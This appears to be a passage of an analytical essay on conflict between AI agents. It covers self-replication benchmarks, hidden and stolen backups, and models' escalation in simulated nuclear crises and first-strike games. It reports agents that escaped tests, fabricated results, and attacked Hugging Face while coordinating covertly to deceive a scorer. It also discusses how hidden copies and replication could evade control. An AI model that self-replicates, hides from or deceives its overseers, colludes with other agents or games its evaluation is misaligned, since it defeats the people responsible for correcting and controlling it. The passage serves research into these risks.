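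Air and colleagues think that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have GPUs suitable even for the models they tested, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. If so, the number of suitable sites may limit B's survival more than the number of backups. Say B has a thousand backups, but only three data centres can run it, and A's strike disables each independently with probability 0.9. B then has a 27% chance of still having somewhere to run, even if every backup survives.

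B can't use a working data centre without access to it. A may have taken over B's accounts, and a new supplier may demand payment and proof of identity. B could avoid this by keeping spare machines ready under separate accounts, but it would have to pay for them in peacetime. The spares would also need a separate power supply, because a strike that cut power to B's other machines might also stop the spares once their batteries and generators ran out.

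Restarting takes time as well. The security specialist Nova DasSarma recommends encrypting old versions of a model and putting them in cold storage, which is cheap storage for rarely used data, and says that restoring a file from it takes several hours. If A needs only two hours to secure the servers it has captured, B's backup will restart too late to retake them. It might still be in time to punish A, since wrecking a factory does as much damage a day later, but A can use the delay to look for the backup.

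The restored copy also has whatever flaw let A in the first time. B has to fix that flaw before reconnecting the copy, or the copy may not last long enough to retaliate.

Suppose each copy again has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the strike, and each survivor has a one-in-four chance of restarting in time to fight. The chance that a given copy retaliates is 2.5%. With twenty independent copies, B has an 88% chance that at least one survives but only a 40% chance of striking back. B needs 28 copies instead of seven to make waiting worthwhile for A, and 44 instead of eleven to make peace safer than it was without copies.

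### What current systems can do

B's chances of recovery would be better if a surviving copy could find new hardware and install itself there without help. Researchers have tested AI systems for these skills because the skills would also help a system escape human control. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, covers four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, extracting model weights from a secured system, installing them on new hardware, and keeping them running there for long periods. The five frontier models it tested succeeded at many of the tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up robust, lasting installations.

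UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did well on simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access, the skills B would need most after a strike.

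UK AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that succeeded at each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four 13% of the time if its failures were independent. AISI also cautioned that even a model that passed every separate test might fail to replicate from start to finish. A second benchmark, SOCK, grades replication and persistence by level. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), models have succeeded at the benchmark's lower levels, including extracting weights protected by simple security.

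*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claims the first end-to-end evidence that existing AI systems could copy themselves. Air and colleagues report that one of the models in that work, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time, but it already had access to the machine that would receive the copy. In their own experiments, the agent had to break into the receiving machine first.

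Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). For OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep, so they copied those of a Qwen model instead. An agent in this position may be able to install a backup but lack the weights it needs to back itself up.

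The Qwen models copied themselves, with Qwen3.6-27B succeeding in 33% of runs on a single GPU. In a separate test, after a single instruction, it spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues put the time for each copy at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Large file transfers and unusual GPU use can reveal such copying, but they are also routine in legitimate AI work.

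The targets were easy, though, because each had one planted flaw and no defensive layers, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. A copy of B that had survived a strike would face even harder conditions, because A would be looking for it.

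Success was less frequent further along the chain. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, which had different flaws. With a single attempt at each, it would get through all three about one time in a thousand. But an agent with several surviving copies could keep trying. If twenty copies each had an independent 6% chance, at least one would succeed 71% of the time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar contrast in an isolated test network, where individual agents often failed to exploit a flaw but the dispersed group was resilient because it had no single point of failure.

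Small models might eventually be able to run in far more places. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports tests of models on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps towards replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

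Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the experiments did not show an autonomous system spreading across real household devices. Such spread would also be slow, with copies taking days to double. If they doubled every three days, one surviving copy would take about a month to become a thousand.

Such a population would be hard to disarm because nobody could switch it off from one place. But its survival would not deter a well-defended rival if the small models were too weak to hurt it. B might use them mainly to keep an encrypted file of the full agent until they had a chance to run it. That would preserve B's lineage, but A could still take the data centre and benefit from it for a long time.

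Current frontier systems therefore look closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one. Their copies have identical weights, depend on scarce hardware and are poor at keeping access to new machines. Better small models and more widely available GPUs would make these systems harder to disarm. The same changes would also help an attacker, which could fill captured servers with its own copies before the victim recovered.

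### Backups that a rival cannot see

B can make its copies harder to destroy by hiding them. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who imagines an AI placing thousands of backups on insecure computers around the world, ready to continue if the original is gone. Ord thinks the AI would then be practically impossible to destroy, because of the political obstacles to erasing every hard drive that might contain a copy.

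Hidden backups deter A only if A believes B has them. With a gain of a = 0.2 from a disarming strike and a loss of c = 0.1, A is deterred only if it thinks B has a better than even chance of surviving in fighting condition. If B has hidden plenty of working copies but A puts that chance at 20%, A attacks anyway, and the copies prolong a war that A might not have started had it known about them.

A might dismiss an announcement that B has hidden copies as a bluff, but B could try to demonstrate it. B could switch off every server it admits to having, then have A send a question that nobody could have predicted. A prompt reply with B's digital signature would be good evidence that something acting for B was running elsewhere. But B would be vulnerable while its servers were off, and A might trace the reply. The reply also wouldn't show how many other copies B had, so A might still hope to destroy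 them all.

Hiding its copies protects B but also prevents it from proving that it has disarmed. Suppose the two agents agree to destroy all their backups, and A's inspectors find each hidden copy with probability 0.8. If B has kept ten, the inspectors will almost certainly find at least one and expose the cheating, but they have only an 11% chance of finding all ten. If B has kept only one, they have a 20% chance of missing it, and B can make more copies from it. A therefore can't be sure that B has disarmed, even if an inspection finds nothing. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* similarly argues that pacts between states against attack would be hard to enforce if advanced AI were undetectable.

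This could make negotiated disarmament fail, but it also makes victory less valuable, because a winner that suspects the loser has hidden backups still needs guards. In the earlier example with guard servers, peace left 880 servers to divide and war left the equivalent of 900. If the winner had to keep 80 servers on guard, war would leave 820, and both agents could do better by keeping the peace.

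### Stolen copies

Every extra copy gives a rival another chance to steal one. Sella Nevo, who has studied how to protect model weights, explains in the 80,000 Hours collection that a thief avoids nearly all the cost of building a model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, but running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (pieces of text). The thief can also remove the model's safeguards and escape any monitoring by the owner.

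The greatest danger to B may be that A can practise on the stolen copy. A can try thousands of attacks on a copy running on its own machines, without the risk of detection that comes with each attack on B's real servers, and then use only the one that works. A might not learn from the copy how B's sensors or network are set up, so some of these attacks would still fail against the real servers. But if A finds a weakness in the weights, every identical copy of B has it, so twenty backups may protect B little more than one would.

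A could also question the stolen copy to learn the smallest share of the servers that B would accept. That would remove some of the uncertainty that leads rivals to fight, but it would leave B worse off, since A could then demand all the rest. If B knew about the theft, it could protect itself by committing to a higher demand afterwards.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, adds that a thief can retrain a stolen model to behave differently. A might alter its copy to serve A's goals and slip it in among B's instances. B could look for altered files by comparing digital fingerprints, which change if any number in the weights changes. This works only if A has not corrupted the programs that make the comparison, and even if a file matches, B can't be sure that a distant server is running it.

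B can have too many copies, because each one is another that A might steal. Suppose A has a 2% chance of stealing each copy before it strikes, and that one stolen copy reveals a flaw they all share. If A steals at least one, its strike has a 90% chance of destroying every copy. Otherwise it has to destroy them one by one, as before.

| Number of copies | Chance that A has stolen one | Chance that at least one survives if A has stolen none | Overall chance that at least one survives |
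|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 38% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 62% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | 43% |
| 100 | 87% | nearly 100% | 22% |

With these illustrative numbers, B does best with about 18 copies. Past that point, an extra copy adds more to the risk of theft than to the chance of surviving a strike.

Repairing the flaw after a theft would help, and Karnofsky notes that even a delay of a few months can matter, because the owner may have a better system by the time the thief succeeds. But B would also have to update its hidden backups, and each update could reveal where a backup is. Any backup that B doesn't update will still have the flaw that A has learned to exploit.

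Cold storage makes theft harder, and DasSarma recommends an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to restore a file without permission. Encryption would protect a stolen file as long as the thief lacked the key. But B would need that key after a strike, when the servers that held it might be gone. If B stored the key beside every backup, A could steal both. B could instead split the key among five sites so that any three pieces would unlock the file, but a strike that destroyed three sites would leave every surviving backup unreadable.

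## How AI agents behave when attack is open to them

Theories of bargaining and deterrence assume that agents weigh possible gains against possible losses. Current AI agents run on language models trained mostly on human writing, and may not choose this way. Researchers have studied their choices in simulated crises and simple games. A real attack that AI agents carried out on a company in July 2026 provides further evidence.

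### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models ran eight invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced those models.

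In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The players led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

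By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne does not report which side used them first, so we can't tell from these figures how often each model started a nuclear exchange rather than responded to one. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the simulation's random accidents turned into a full attack.

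Deadlines changed the results. In nine games, the players knew only that the crisis could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. In one of these, it was behind on the last turn and launched a tactical strike because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

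This resembles the motive for a preventive attack, except that the pressure to act comes from a deadline instead of a rival's growth. But the deadline scenarios also described more serious dangers, such as the overthrow of the player's government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of those dangers.

In one scenario, which closely matches Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, each side was told that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. Claude, playing against Gemini, doubted the intelligence reports, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and went on to win.

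Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents de-escalated even less often after tactical nuclear use, though Payne gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% in another. To judge whether the threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

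No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The scoring may partly explain this. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory from the other. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but destroyed no territory, so in Fearon's terms, settling saved almost nothing unless both sides launched all-out attacks at once. In a scenario about mineral deposits, the winner took everything, so the models could not divide the prize either. The models did not see the numbers behind each action, but they could see who was gaining territory.

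The games also give some evidence about whether models do what they say they will. When Claude chose a low-level action, it had announced something similar 84% of the time. When it chose an action in the middle of the scale, such as a nuclear threat, it had announced something milder 70% of the time. A rival that judged such an agent by its record in small disputes would trust its announcements too much in large ones.

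Copies of one model also fought each other when their instructions made them rivals. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These games support the argument that a shared design is not enough to prevent conflict, but they do not show that models have indexical preferences of their own, because Payne assigned the opposing goals.

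### A game with a first-strike advantage

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game to study the temptation to strike first. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or wait, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other waits, second best if both wait, third best if both attack, and worst if it waits while the other attacks.

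GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of this basic version, in which they did not know how long the game would last. They also played 20 games of each of three variations. One added a third agent, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and the third let them send each other messages.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Agents that attacked |
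|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52 of 80 (65%) | 79 of 160 (49%) |
| Third agent | 65 of 80 (81%) | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Known length | 80 of 80 (100%) | 132 of 160 (83%) |
| Messages | 34 of 80 (43%) | 41 of 160 (26%) |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before either agent had done anything to alarm the other. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". But models responded very differently to the same incentives. Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33% of Claude Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, reasoning that many peaceful periods were worth more than one successful attack.

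When the agents knew the length of the game, many reasoned backwards from the end. Attacking is the better choice in the tenth and last period, when there is no future left to protect. An agent that expects an attack in the tenth period has no reason to wait in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period. Two digital agents might reason the same way if they both knew when one of them would be shut down or replaced.

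Adding a third agent made each agent more likely to attack, so the extra wars did not occur only because there was one more possible attacker. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, by contrast, additional rivals discourage attack. Under Chupilkin's rules, a third agent posed another threat, but attacking two rivals was no harder than attacking one.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Some agents used these non-binding messages to propose rules, such as one period's warning before an attack. But agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, and 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first. So most of the reduction must have come from the prospect of communicating or from the changed instructions, rather than from anything the agents told each other.

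The instructions for Chupilkin's game ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, and did not specify whether payoffs added up over time. The game therefore cannot be used to test the earlier threshold for waiting, 1 − a/c, which depends on the ratio of the first-strike advantage to the losses from fighting. No known experiment varies either quantity while holding everything else constant, or offers the agents trade as an alternative to attack. So it is still unknown whether language models attack more often when they would lose less by fighting. Researchers could find out by adding numerical payoffs to the game and then reducing the losses from fighting.

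### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been assigned ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw gave an attacker no way in. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

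OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

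Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one thought it malicious and refused. The agents with impossible tasks had little to lose within the test, since they would fail unless they cheated. This fits the idea that agents are more likely to attack when they have little to lose, but it does not show that these agents weighed what they could lose.

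The agents were also well organised. One of them assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that might cause their own task to fail, because the results would help the group.

One possible explanation is that the agents identified with copies of themselves, as Meinke predicts AI agents will learn to do. But they also had a common interest, because a general method of fooling the scorer would help all of them and one agent's success took nothing from another. Some of those that took risks for the group also believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing a flag too early, so they sacrificed less than it seems.

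The incident is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes attack without being told to if an attack helps with a task, and that hundreds of them can act together. It is not an example of failed bargaining, because the agents and Hugging Face were not competing for anything they could have divided, and the agents made no demand that Hugging Face could have accepted. The agents also showed no preference for their own survival or for owning resources. Each may have wanted its own run to pass, but this goal came from the task and did not set the agents against each other.

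The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that this affected nothing important to its conclusions, except as noted in the report.

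The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents. The agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from test environments or fabricated results. The total does not show how common attacks are, because it combines escapes with fabricated results and comes without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Role-play and unstable preferences

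A model that launches missiles in a simulated crisis may be imitating the leaders in its training data, or playing the part that its instructions describe. Payne encouraged such role-playing by describing one leader as a risk-taker who liked dramatic gestures, and by telling players who faced the overthrow of their government that "all options must be considered". Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the three models behaved differently under the same instructions. The differences show that the choice of model matters, but all three might have been more peaceful with neutral instructions.

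Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country the model advised and the wording of the question. In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

The share of escalation answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in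 Japanese than in English.

Repeated decisions could explain part of the difference between the low rates in this benchmark and Payne's results. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. If two players each used nuclear weapons at that rate, the chance of at least one use in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would be 46%. Differences in the models, scoring and instructions may explain the rest.

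The role-play objection applies less to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were not acting as national leaders and the target was real. But OpenAI had given them a hacking exercise, which may have made breaking into another system seem a natural next step, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how often agents would attack during ordinary work. The case also suggests a limit to the objection, because digital agents will usually have instructions of some kind, and a tendency to attack under certain instructions is dangerous whether or not it reflects a deeper preference.

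Current models may not have stable preferences. Jensen and colleagues asked models each question about their escalation scenarios five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. The answers could also vary because models normally generate text with some randomness.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models have preferences about what happens to them. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or the loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model with a preference against deletion should have given up a point more often as the severity rose. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

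Across eight models and six kinds of penalty or reward, 26 of the 48 combinations showed no detectable trade-off. Only five showed what Mikaelson and colleagues consider coherent preferences, or four according to the percentage in the paper's introduction. If models were equally indifferent to real threats, a rival would struggle to deter them by threatening deletion. But none of the penalties or rewards in this test were real, and the models were instructed to maximise their points, so a model that always chose 3 may simply have been following instructions.

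An agent without stable preferences may still get into conflicts. A rival needs some idea of what the agent will do before it can find a deal that will last. If the agent's choices vary between runs, it cannot give the rival that information, even if it hides nothing. Suppose agent B attacks in 5% of runs and lets a rival, A, test a copy ten times. There is a 60% chance that A sees no attack and concludes that B is safe. If 100 instances of B then face the same decision, about five will attack, and A may retaliate against all 100.
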